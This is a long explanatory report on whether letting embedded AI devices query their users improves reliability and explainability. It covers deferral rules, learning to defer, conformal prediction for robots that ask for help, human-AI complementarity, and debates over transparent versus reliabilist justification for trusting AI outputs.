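# Does user interaction make embedded AI more reliable and explainable?

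## The claim that an interface makes embedded AI reliable and explainable

A driverless taxi should treat a traffic light with no power as a four-way stop. Waymo, which runs such taxis in San Francisco, built its cars to do this without help, though a car occasionally requests a "confirmation check" from a person before it goes. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, requests for confirmation piled up, and late answers added to the existing congestion.

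Remote staff, whom the company calls "fleet response" agents, answer such requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The passenger is not involved. A household robot comes closer to asking its own user. iRobot's *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review* describes an optional feature for camera-equipped Roomba robot vacuums. The robot photographs the obstacles it detects and sends the pictures to the owner's phone. The owner tells it to avoid the object or clean around it in future, or picks "Not an obstacle" if there was nothing there. However, a detected obstacle triggers the picture, and iRobot mentions no threshold of uncertainty.

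In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Schöning and Westerkamp (2023), two engineers at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences in Germany, propose this kind of exchange as a general method. They want AI inside devices to query its user whenever it is uncertain, and they predict that human-machine interaction "will make AI more reliable and explainable". This prediction depends on users as well as machines, because a query helps only if the user can answer it correctly and in time.

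### Embedded AI and its limits

Embedded AI is an AI model that runs inside a device such as a car, a camera, a robot or a medical instrument. The hardware ranges from microcontrollers, which are cheap single-chip computers that can run on a battery, to graphics processors and local servers that draw watts. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports that microcontrollers have a few kilobytes to several hundred kilobytes of working memory, often have less than one megabyte of storage, and draw milliwatts or even microwatts. Many of them have no circuitry for arithmetic with decimal fractions.

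Engineers shrink neural networks to fit them onto small chips. One common method, described in *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), keeps the network's structure but stores its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely. A million parameters take up four megabytes at 32 bits each and one megabyte at 8 bits, which is still too much for a typical system of this class, with 64 to 256 kilobytes of memory. It is also hard to predict whether a network will fit. In *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model*, Zales, Sharma and Srivastava (2026) tested sixteen movement-tracking networks that a search had selected by counting arithmetic operations. Only nine fitted on the board with the least memory.

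Time and energy are just as limited. In another of their tests, the device had to produce an answer every 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds. A faster clock cut the energy used per answer from 17.1 to 8.0 millijoules, but the power the board drew while waiting for the next one cancelled 97% of the saving. A device that waits for a person also uses energy while it waits.

Somvanshi and colleagues give three reasons not to send hard cases to a large model on a server: the round trip takes too long for driving or drones, the data may be private, and constant transmission drains the battery. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026) points out that some devices, such as environmental and industrial sensors, also work without continuous power or a connection. This is part of the case for asking the user, since a device that cannot reach a bigger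 model may still have a person next to it. But a confidence estimate, a picture of the model's reasons and a screen to show them on all take memory, power and time from the device's main task.

### Reliability, explainability and trust

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the American standards agency NIST adopts an international definition of reliability: an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. By this definition, a correct answer that comes too late is a failure, and a device that works well on an ordinary day may work badly in a blackout. A claim about reliability should also specify whether it concerns the AI alone or the AI together with the person it asks, because asking can make the two together more reliable without making the model any less fallible.

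NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms inside a system that shows how it reached its decision. It distinguishes this from interpretability, which concerns why the system made that decision and what the output means for the user's purpose. If a robot vacuum swerves around a cable, a map of the pixels that drove the classification would belong to explainability, and a message that cables tangle in the brushes would belong to interpretability. Either can convince the user and still be wrong, because an explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes what made the model give its output. A user who sees only the display usually can't check this.

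NIST lists reliability and explainability as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, and it warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate. The claim that an interface provides both is therefore two separate claims. For example, Waymo's confirmation checks could make its cars safer without explaining the cars' behavior.

Trust is a separate concept, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify relying on it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds this distinction in both philosophy and psychology. It adds that trust depends on the task, so a driver may sensibly trust a car on the motorway but distrust it in snow.

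Users' attitudes to a system can change when the system does not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports experiments in which people gave feedback to a program that sorted texts by topic. Participants in every condition came to think that the program was getting more accurate, although its accuracy never changed. When the task was finding objects in pictures, participants thought a program with constant accuracy was getting worse. A manufacturer who asked only the first set of users would conclude that its interface had improved the product, so a questionnaire about trust cannot settle whether an interface makes a device more reliable.

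### The AI does the work and the user helps

Schöning and Westerkamp start from the fact that nobody can fully inspect or test a deep neural network, so AI applications will have unknown blind spots until someone can. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) likewise warns that networks can perform poorly on inputs that differ only slightly from their training data. Its example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system had difficulty identifying a possible threat, and they had given the car no way to detect that the driver was distracted. The article attributes the death directly to these two choices.

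The proposal continues as follows. Developers build the network as small as the task allows, because a small network has fewer parameters to go wrong and leaves room on the chip for an interface. The network does nearly all of the work. When its output is uncertain, or it detects a situation critical to safety or security, it refers the case to the user through a minimal interface. The user, who is the expert on the task, supplies the conceptual understanding the network lacks by deciding the case and teaching the system. Since the questions are rare, the user's workload stays low, and it falls further as the system improves. Manufacturers can sell such a device years before a fully automatic one would be safe enough, and what they learn from devices in use helps them develop the fully automatic one.

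This proposal is attractive, mainly because it requires no breakthrough, but it depends on the device doing two things. The AI has to detect when it is having difficulty, which it may fail to do in a blind spot. The device must also turn the network's internal representation into a problem description that a person can understand. Schöning and Westerkamp say so themselves, and add that existing visualisation methods need more research before they meet users' needs. The interface therefore cannot work until the device can produce the explanation that the interface is supposed to provide.

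They compare their proposal with two designs that don't involve a user, both from *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022). A closed-loop controller repeatedly measures a process, compares the result with a target and corrects the process, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conventional controllers handle some complicated processes badly, so engineers may want to use a neural network instead. But they cannot test every input, and the network may produce a dangerous output for an input that falls between the ones they tested.

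One of the designs keeps a conventional controller ready as a fall-back path. A safety switch disables the AI when, for instance, a value crosses a threshold, and the conventional controller takes over. Schöning and colleagues regard setting the switch, rather than providing the fall-back path, as the hard part. In the other design, the conventional controller always stays in charge and the AI fine-tunes its output within fixed bounds. If the controller opens a valve to 40% and the bounds are five points either way, the valve ends up between 35% and 45% whatever the network computes. Because the network's influence has a known maximum, engineers can test the whole arrangement against safety requirements. However, a network limited to five points cannot fully correct a controller that is wrong by twenty.

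Compared with these designs, asking the user looks much like the fall-back path with a person replacing the conventional controller. Something still has to decide when the AI should step aside, which is the hard part. Schöning and colleagues cite computing times below 10 milliseconds for deep networks on suitable chips, and no user can answer within a control cycle close to that short. For fast control tasks with a decent conventional controller, the bounded design seems the better choice. The case for asking the user seems stronger when no conventional program could take over, as when a robot must tell a cable from a shadow, and the device has time to stop and wait. This comparison is theoretical, because neither work includes an experiment comparing built versions of the designs.

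The proposal's name can be confusing because Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use "AI-in-the-loop" for the opposite arrangement, in which the human decides and the AI assists. In their example, a physician prescribes steroids to a diabetic patient with an injured knee. The AI suggests that she reconsider, and she may do so or overrule it because the pain is acute. They use "human-in-the-loop" for a system that decides for itself and asks people for specific help, which would include Schöning and Westerkamp's device.

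The distinction affects how a system should be evaluated. Natarajan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a fair measure when the AI decides, but that when the human decides, the test should be what the human achieves with the system, such as better health for the patient. Both tests apply to a device that asks its user to decide some cases. The device's accuracy matters most of the time, and the user's accuracy matters in the cases it hands over. From here on, this report uses "AI-in-the-loop" in Schöning and Westerkamp's sense.

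### What Schöning and Westerkamp tested

Their experiment concerned an earlier stage, when a developer chooses a network before training. In an image-recognition network, each layer has a receptive field, the patch of the input picture that can influence the layer's output. If the network's structure does not suit the size of the pictures, some layers add nothing to its performance. A software tool can find these layers from the network's layout alone, without any training. It draws the network as a diagram and colours unproductive layers red and borderline ones orange, so that the developer can remove them to make the network smaller.

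Sixteen students of computer science, electrical engineering and mechatronics looked at diagrams of three variants of ResNet18, an image-recognition network. Without the colours, eleven (68.8%) wrongly picked the 18-layer network as the most accurate. The interviewer then introduced the colours and asked again, and eight (50%) correctly picked the 17-layer network. At most five could have picked it the first time, so the number of correct answers rose by at least three.

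This result is modest. The same students answered both times, about the same three networks, and no control group took a second look without the colours. Half of the students still chose wrongly, and sixteen people guessing at random among three networks would get eight or more right about one time in eight. All sixteen called the tool helpful, but that shows only that they liked it. Asked which network they would try first, eleven chose the smallest, with 11 layers, and some explained afterwards that it would need few resources to train and might already be good enough. That answer is sensible and fits the aim of small networks, but it has little to do with whether the colours helped them judge accuracy.

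The study evaluated a tool for developers. It did not involve a running device, an uncertain AI or a user who had to answer a question. Schöning and Westerkamp proposed that the AI ask its user during operation, but they did not test this.

### Four things an interface may do

The word "interface" covers at least four functions, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

An interface may let the device pass a case to a person to decide, which engineers call deferral. The share of cases that the AI still decides is its coverage. Waymo's confirmation checks come close to deferral. Passing on a case does not change the model or require an explanation, although a person who sees only "please confirm" has little information to base a decision on. Whether deferral improves reliability depends on which cases the device passes on and how well the person decides them.

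The interface may also show reasons for the AI's output, such as a highlighted region of an image, a confidence figure, or a sentence about what the sensors detected. The AI may already have produced that output, so the display changes the result only if the user acts differently because of it. Experiments are needed to test whether users then act better, and a display that makes them more confident in a wrong output does harm.

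When an interface answers questions, the user starts the exchange. A driver might ask why the car braked, or whether it would have braked for an empty carton. Schöning and Westerkamp's proposal does not include this kind of exchange, since in their design the device asks the questions and the user replies.

Finally, an interface may accept corrections, which is what people mean when they say that the user will teach the AI. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, a user can relabel a case that the model got wrong, change the weight it gives to a feature, or edit its explanation so that later versions reason differently. Repeated corrections can also keep a model up to date when conditions no longer match its training data. The Roomba's "Not an obstacle" button is a household example. It relies on a display, since the owner could hardly correct the robot without seeing the photograph.

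Correction has longer-lasting effects than the other three. A wrong correction can cause errors in every similar case that follows, whereas a wrong answer to a case the device has handed over affects only that case. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a system that learns from people has to judge how credible they are.

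## When asking a person improves reliability: the formal results

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a machine should decline to answer, an ability researchers call the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. If the machine's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should decline whenever 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, so the machine answers when p is above 0.8. It makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. This suits a small chip, which only has to work out whether p is above the threshold.

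The designer still has to choose c, and a manufacturer may not know how bad an interruption is for its customers compared with an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rules for two alternatives to choosing c. The designer can cap the error rate on the answered cases and let the machine answer as many as possible, or fix the coverage and minimise the errors. Fixing the coverage seems more practical for a household device, because a manufacturer can find out how many questions a day people will tolerate.

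*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the machine's probability estimates contain errors, as neural networks' estimates often do, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a robot vacuum that is overconfident about cables but not about socks would need a stricter threshold for cables. Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, regardless of who receives it or how well they handle it.

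### The break-even rule

When a device hands its uncertain cases to a person, the accuracy of the two together is a weighted average:

system accuracy = coverage × AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × person's accuracy on the deferred cases

If the AI decided everything, the formula would be the same, except that the last term would contain the AI's accuracy on the deferred cases instead of the person's. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from asking:

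gain = (1 − coverage) × (person's accuracy on the deferred cases − AI's accuracy on the same cases)

Deferring to a person improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases. Neither one's accuracy on the other cases affects the gain, so a user can improve the device's results despite being less accurate than it overall, or worsen them despite being more accurate.

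Suppose a device handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, so it is 90% accurate. It defers to the user on the 100 cases it is least sure about, which include 60 of its errors. The device would have been right on the other 40, so deferring improves accuracy only if the user gets more than 40 of the 100 right. The table shows the results under different conditions.

| Who decides the 100 deferred cases | Errors in the 900 kept cases | Errors in the 100 deferred cases | Overall accuracy |
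|---|---|---|---|
| The device itself | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| A person who is 80% right | 40 | 20 | 94% |
| A person who is 40% right | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| A person who is 80% right but answers only half in time; the device uses its own answer for the rest | 40 | 40 | 92% |
| The same person, but the device gives no answer when the person is late | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| A person who is 80% right, with the 100 cases picked at random | 90 | 20 | 89% |

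When the device defers 100 cases at random, they contain only about 10 of its errors. The user makes 20 errors on them, so the total rises to 110. The same user can therefore reduce or increase errors, depending on how well the device selects the cases to defer.

The user's answer also has to arrive in time, since a late answer counts as a failure. If the device falls back on its own answer, the gain is proportional to the share of user answers that arrive in time. If it has no answer to fall back on, the 50 late cases all fail and the benefit disappears. A device that asks its user therefore needs a default that suits its situation for when nobody replies, since stopping may be a good default for a robot vacuum but is a bad one for a car on a motorway.

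Even a perfect user could only raise the accuracy to 96%, because the device was confident about its other 40 errors and never asked about them. Lowering the threshold for asking would catch some of these, but it would also add questions the device would have answered correctly. The device already asks 40 such questions. A user who is equally accurate on all deferred cases will get 8 of them wrong and fix 48 of the 60 real errors, so the 100 questions prevent a net 40 errors. They are worth asking only if an error is more than two and a half times as bad as a question.

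### Learning to defer

A device that follows Chow's rule can violate the break-even rule, because it uses only its own confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. The paper proposes "learning to defer", in which the model trains on records of the person's decisions as well as on the correct answers, so that it learns where the person is likely to do better. It also proves that the reject option is the special case of this method in which the person does equally well on every case.

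In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that an AI minimises total errors by deferring in exactly those cases where its best answer is no more likely to be right than the person's. A device whose answer is 60% likely to be right should therefore keep a case that its user would get right half the time. If its answer is 90% likely to be right, it should still hand over a case that the user would get right 99% of the time, provided that asking has no drawbacks.

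Madras and colleagues tested their method on data about criminal defendants and hospital patients, using programs in place of people. In one test, the program had information that the model lacked, but they flipped 30% of the program's decisions about one subgroup, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations still beat either one alone, because the model learned to defer more on the subgroup where the program was reliable. A model with an ordinary reject option did worse at every rate of deferral. This confirms that a less accurate partner can help, although a program that errs at a fixed rate is a much simpler partner than a person.

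The method is particularly relevant to small networks. Mozannar and Sontag generated artificial data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert handled well, and used models that could only draw straight boundaries between classes. A model fitted to both groups did badly, while one trained together with the deferral rule could leave the expert's group to the expert and specialise in the other. Over 200 trials, joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with the expert's. It requires only one extra network output, so it adds almost nothing to the device's workload.

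This supports Schöning and Westerkamp's plan to combine a small network with a user, since a network that can leave some cases to a person can use its limited capacity for the rest. But the manufacturer has to collect examples of how users decide before it sells the device. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to err in similar ways. A device trained this way would suit a typical user but might ask an unusual one the wrong questions. Newer work, including *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), also covers settings with several experts.

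### How much deferral could gain

Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test with real human labels. Fifty online workers had sorted each of 10,000 small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and horses. Mozannar and Sontag drew from these labels at random to simulate an average worker, who was right 95.22% of the time. With their best method, the AI and worker together were right 96.29% of the time. The AI classified 52% of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the rest to the worker.

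With these numbers, the formula implies that the worker was right on about 93% of the photographs handed over, two percentage points below the worker's usual accuracy. Photographs that confuse the AI therefore tend to confuse people too, and a manufacturer who measured users on ordinary cases would overestimate how much they can help. The worker also had to label almost half of the photographs to achieve the gain. A simpler method, which compared separate estimates of the AI's and the worker's confidence, handed over only a fifth, but its combined accuracy was 95.09%, no better than the worker's alone.

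Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, estimated the highest accuracy that an AI could achieve by deferring to a person when judging whether a wildlife photograph contains an animal. Their AI was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. An oracle that picked the better of the two for every photograph would have been right 99.4% of the time. The AI and the volunteer were therefore both wrong on the other 0.6%, about five times as often as if their errors had been independent.

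A real device has no such oracle, so Bondi and colleagues searched for two cut-offs on the AI's score and had the AI defer when its score fell between them. They also limited the share of photographs it could hand over. They chose to defer 1%, which still improved in expectation on either the AI or the volunteer alone. That rate is much closer to the rare questions Schöning and Westerkamp have in mind. The estimate uses labels volunteers had already provided, so it assumes that people are equally accurate when an AI hands them a case.

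### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks for help

All of these methods need a good estimate of when the AI will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that gives a guarantee even when the AI's confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a large language model, in a system called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

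The robot's language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these probabilities are accurate.

To find out how far to trust the model's probabilities, the developers collect calibration cases, in which they already know the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a lower probability produces a higher score. The developers sort the scores from low to high and choose a cut-off according to the success rate they want. In the basic version of the method, with 400 cases and a target of 85%, the cut-off is the 341st score.

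Suppose the 341st score is 0.9. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a model probability of at least 0.1. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.1, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.95, only one option remains and the robot acts. The person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

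The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration score is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. Whenever that happens, the correct option is in the set. The guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, though a worse model produces larger sets and so asks more questions.

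This basic guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so the one they did collect could fall short of the target. Ren and colleagues therefore made the cut-off stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. For multi-step tasks, they scored each sequence by its least probable correct step. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

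### What the robots achieved

In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions with vague phrases such as "a few blocks". Over 200 trials in each of three settings, KnowNo stayed closer to the target of 85% success than any of the alternatives. The most comparable alternative, Simple Set, used the model's probabilities without adjusting them and added options until their total probability passed a threshold. At some levels of success, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

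Ren and colleagues then tested physical robots. An arm that knew only some of a person's preferences had to sort toy food according to them, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks with KnowNo, 72% with Simple Set and 38% without help. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of the steps and Simple Set at 72%. In an office kitchen, another robot had to dispose of rotten food or choose a microwave-safe bowl. The target was 85%, and the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time with KnowNo and 62% without help.

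These are large improvements, but the sorting robot asked for help in 92% of its trials and the kitchen robot in 67%. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a household robot would probably ask less often. Still, the results conflict with Schöning and Westerkamp's expectation that questions will be rare, and the conflict is greater for small models. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model, PaLM-2L, with the weaker GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, the plans were correct just as often, but the rate of asking rose to 86%. Both models are far too large for a microcontroller, and a model small enough to fit on one would have to ask even more often to meet the guarantee.

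### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so a device may lose it when its user needs it most. If developers calibrate a robot in tidy kitchens, the guarantee does not cover a messy one. The power cut in San Francisco was this kind of change for Waymo's cars, because dark traffic signals suddenly became common.

The person also has to answer correctly. Ren and colleagues assumed this throughout their experiments and left human error to future work. Suppose someone helping the kitchen robot chose wrongly one time in ten. Since the robot asked in 67% of its trials, its rate of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, which is below the target.

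The guarantee holds only on average, so it can fail for a particular kind of request. If nine requests in ten are ordinary and one involves something dangerous, a robot that handles 94% of the ordinary requests and 4% of the dangerous ones still succeeds 85% of the time. A manufacturer who cares about the dangerous requests would have to collect enough examples of them to calibrate for them separately.

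Finally, the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects around it and can carry out the action. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. A device that confidently misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic may detect no ambiguity and so never ask the user.

### When two judges beat the better one

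A person and an AI show complementarity, or synergy, when together they do better than either would alone. This is a stricter standard than the one used so far, which is whether a person improves on the AI alone. A device can be useful without meeting it. For example, if a user would get 97% of 1,000 cases right by deciding them all, a device that gets 94% right while asking the user about 100 of them is less accurate but saves 900 decisions. Synergy matters more in medicine, where the doctor could decide every case without the AI.

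Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when a person and an algorithm together can be more accurate than either alone. In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5 and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the doctor is better with one and the algorithm with the other. If the doctor relies mostly on whichever is worse for each type, the average error rises to 0.79, which is worse than either alone. If she relies more on whichever is better, it falls to 0.53, which is still worse than the algorithm alone. If she relies on the algorithm in the same way but their strengths differ more, the error falls to 0.45, which is better than either alone.

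The general condition concerns the weight, between 0 and 1, that the final decision gives to the person. Where the AI is the better of the two on average, there is synergy exactly when

(person's average error − AI's average error) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with the AI's relative difficulty

The AI's relative difficulty is how far its error on a type of case exceeds its own average, minus the same figure for the person. The covariance is large when the person gets more weight on the cases where the AI does relatively badly. In the successful example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The pair beats the algorithm by the difference, 0.05.

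It follows that synergy is impossible if either the person or the device is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if the person's weight is the same for every type. In deferral, that weight is always 0 or 1. Deferring cases at random gives the person the same average weight on every type, which is why it produced 89% in the earlier example, between the device's 90% and the person's 80%.

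Another of their examples shows how the usual rule of asking when unsure can fail. The algorithm's errors are 0.53 on the harder type of patient and 0.47 on the easier type, and the doctor's are 1.48 and 0.02. The average error would be 0.98 if the algorithm handed the harder type to the doctor, but 0.28 if it handed over the easier type instead. The AI should hand over the cases where the person has the greatest advantage over it, which may not be the ones where it is least sure.

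Donahue and colleagues assume that on each type of case, the pair's error lies between the person's and the AI's. This is reasonable when someone chooses between two answers, but it excludes cases where an explanation leads the user to notice something that neither the user nor the AI would have found alone. If an interface could reliably help users do this, the impossibility results would not apply to it, but finding out whether one can would require experiments with users.

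### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

A device and its user can each state their confidence and follow whoever is more certain. This can fail even if both are calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. In a made-up example of this failure, a robot and its owner both judge whether each of 120 photographs shows a cable.

| Photographs | Robot's probability of a cable | Owner's probability of a cable | Photographs with a cable |
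|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability of a cable to 100 photographs, 90 of which contain one, and a 20% probability to another 20, 4 of which contain one. Alone, each makes 14 errors. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following the more confident one produces 24 errors. Averaging their probabilities also produces 24.

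Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes or no will in some situation do worse than the least accurate judge, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge. Asking the user whenever the device's confidence is below 80% is such a rule. A manufacturer therefore cannot prove it safe for all users and settings, even if the device and every user are perfectly calibrated.

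The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that asking usually fails. It covers only yes-or-no questions in which both kinds of error count equally, and it assumes that nobody knows how the judges' errors coincide. In the cable example, someone with a record of past photographs would notice that there is never a cable when the two disagree. Answering "no" in those cases leaves only 4 errors. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires this kind of joint data, which learning to defer uses. A device maker needs to test the AI and its users on the same cases, because separate accuracy figures do not show whether their errors coincide.

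The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain, whatever the other judge thinks. KnowNo's guarantee similarly assumes a person who always chooses correctly. Peng and colleagues suggest a practical version, in which either the AI or the person makes the decisions and the other only overrides obvious mistakes. An owner who looks at a photograph of an empty floor can safely tell the robot that there is nothing there. However, 95% confidence is not enough, because the user may be wrong in exactly the cases that the device hands over.

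## What a user needs in order to act correctly on a display

Most displays settle a question less clearly than a photograph of an empty floor does. A user who sees a confidence figure or a highlighted region must still decide whether to follow the device, and philosophers disagree about what would justify following it.

### Reasons or a track record

One side holds that people may rely on an output only if they have some insight into how the system produced it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this position transparency and give an example that shows its appeal. A program classifies a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he has $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. A reviewer might suspect that the program classified him this way because of his origin. A report on the influence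 of each input shows that the result came mainly from his marital status, relationship and education, which the reviewer could not have learned from an accuracy figure for the whole program.

However, the tool that writes such a report is also a program, and it may describe the first one incorrectly. A third program used to check it could be wrong too, so at some point the user has to accept a tool without seeing inside it. A user can also understand an output without knowing whether it is correct. "Melanoma, because the mole is asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm" clearly explains what the program did, but the mole may still be harmless.

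Defenders of transparency can reply that partial insight is enough if it exposes a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, however well the program did in tests.

On the other side, computational reliabilists hold that a well-tested process can justify belief in its outputs even if nobody can see inside it. Durán and Formanek developed this view for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. According to Durán and Pozzi, the evidence for reliability includes technical tests, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, and scrutiny by other researchers. For example, a machine-learning system identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other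 scientists warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution for those patients, which improved the recommendation without anyone looking inside the system.

Reliabilism suits small devices, because the manufacturer does the testing before the sale and the chip needs no memory or power for explanations. It also matches how people use thermometers, which few of them could explain. But its formal definition requires only that a system produce valid outputs more often than not, so a device that is wrong 40% of the time would pass. A reliabilist can demand a higher rate, but at any rate below 100%, a generally reliable system can still wrongly declare a patient healthy. Durán and Pozzi raise this objection themselves, and add that a judgement based on a few indicators might change if others were available. They still credit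 reliabilism with a significant advantage, though Durán helped to develop the view and so is not a neutral judge of it.

I think the dispute is smaller than it looks.

Users can decide from a device's track record whether to use it at all and what to do by default, while the reasons it displays may show that a particular output is an exception. The reasons can only show this if they look different when the device is wrong, which someone has to test. Testing also avoids having to explain the explaining tool with yet another tool, because developers can try it on cases with known answers. The case for transparency is strongest in situations that no test covered, where users may have only the reasons to judge the output by.

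### When overriding helps

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its user would be right in 80% of any group of them. The AI explains each output, and the explanation looks odd for 10% of its correct outputs. The user overrides the AI whenever the explanation looks odd. Whether this helps depends on how many of the AI's 100 errors also have odd-looking explanations.

| | Half of the errors look odd | A fifth of the errors look odd |
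|---|---|---|
| Errors that look odd | 50 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that look odd | 90 | 90 |
| Odd-looking cases the user gets right | 112 of 140 | 88 of 110 |
| Other cases the AI gets right | 810 of 860 | 810 of 890 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.2% | 89.8% |

With the better display, a user who overrides the AI when its output looks odd is more accurate than the AI, which is right 90% of the time. With the worse display, doing this brings the user's accuracy below 90%, even though errors still look odd twice as often as correct outputs do.

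The break-even rule says that overriding helps only if the user is more accurate than the AI on the odd-looking cases. The AI is right in 64% of them with the better display and 82% with the worse one. The user's accuracy is 80%, so overriding helps only with the better display. Overriding odd-looking cases improves accuracy only if more than 22.5% of the errors look odd.

Overriding the AI when its explanation looks odd can help at first but reduce accuracy after the AI improves. If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 97% and the explanations look odd at the same rates as in the first column, overriding lowers the accuracy to 96.3%. The user couldn't tell this from the display. The example also generously assumes that users are right 80% of the time on any case, though cases that confuse an AI often confuse people too. If the user were right on only 60% of the odd-looking cases, overriding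 would lower the accuracy to 89.4% even with the better display.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. In their central example, an AI judges whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path takes a long time, but if the AI answers yes and draws one, the user can quickly trace it. The user accepts the answers that pass this check and has to solve only the other mazes.

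Even an AI that is usually wrong can help users who can tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. The AI they use is right only 10% of the time, but they always recognize its correct answers. By using those answers and sorting the remaining images themselves, they raise their accuracy to 82% and 55%.

Most explanations do not work like the path through the maze, because they describe how the AI reached its answer. If a program calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in it, the highlights look convincing even if the review ends by calling the film terrible. Conversely, if the AI is right for a bad reason, the explanation may lead the user to reject a correct answer. A user who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

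An explanation can therefore be useful for a single decision without being faithful, and even a faithful one may not help. For example, a path through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, even if the AI found the answer another way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model or help users learn over time what it can do.

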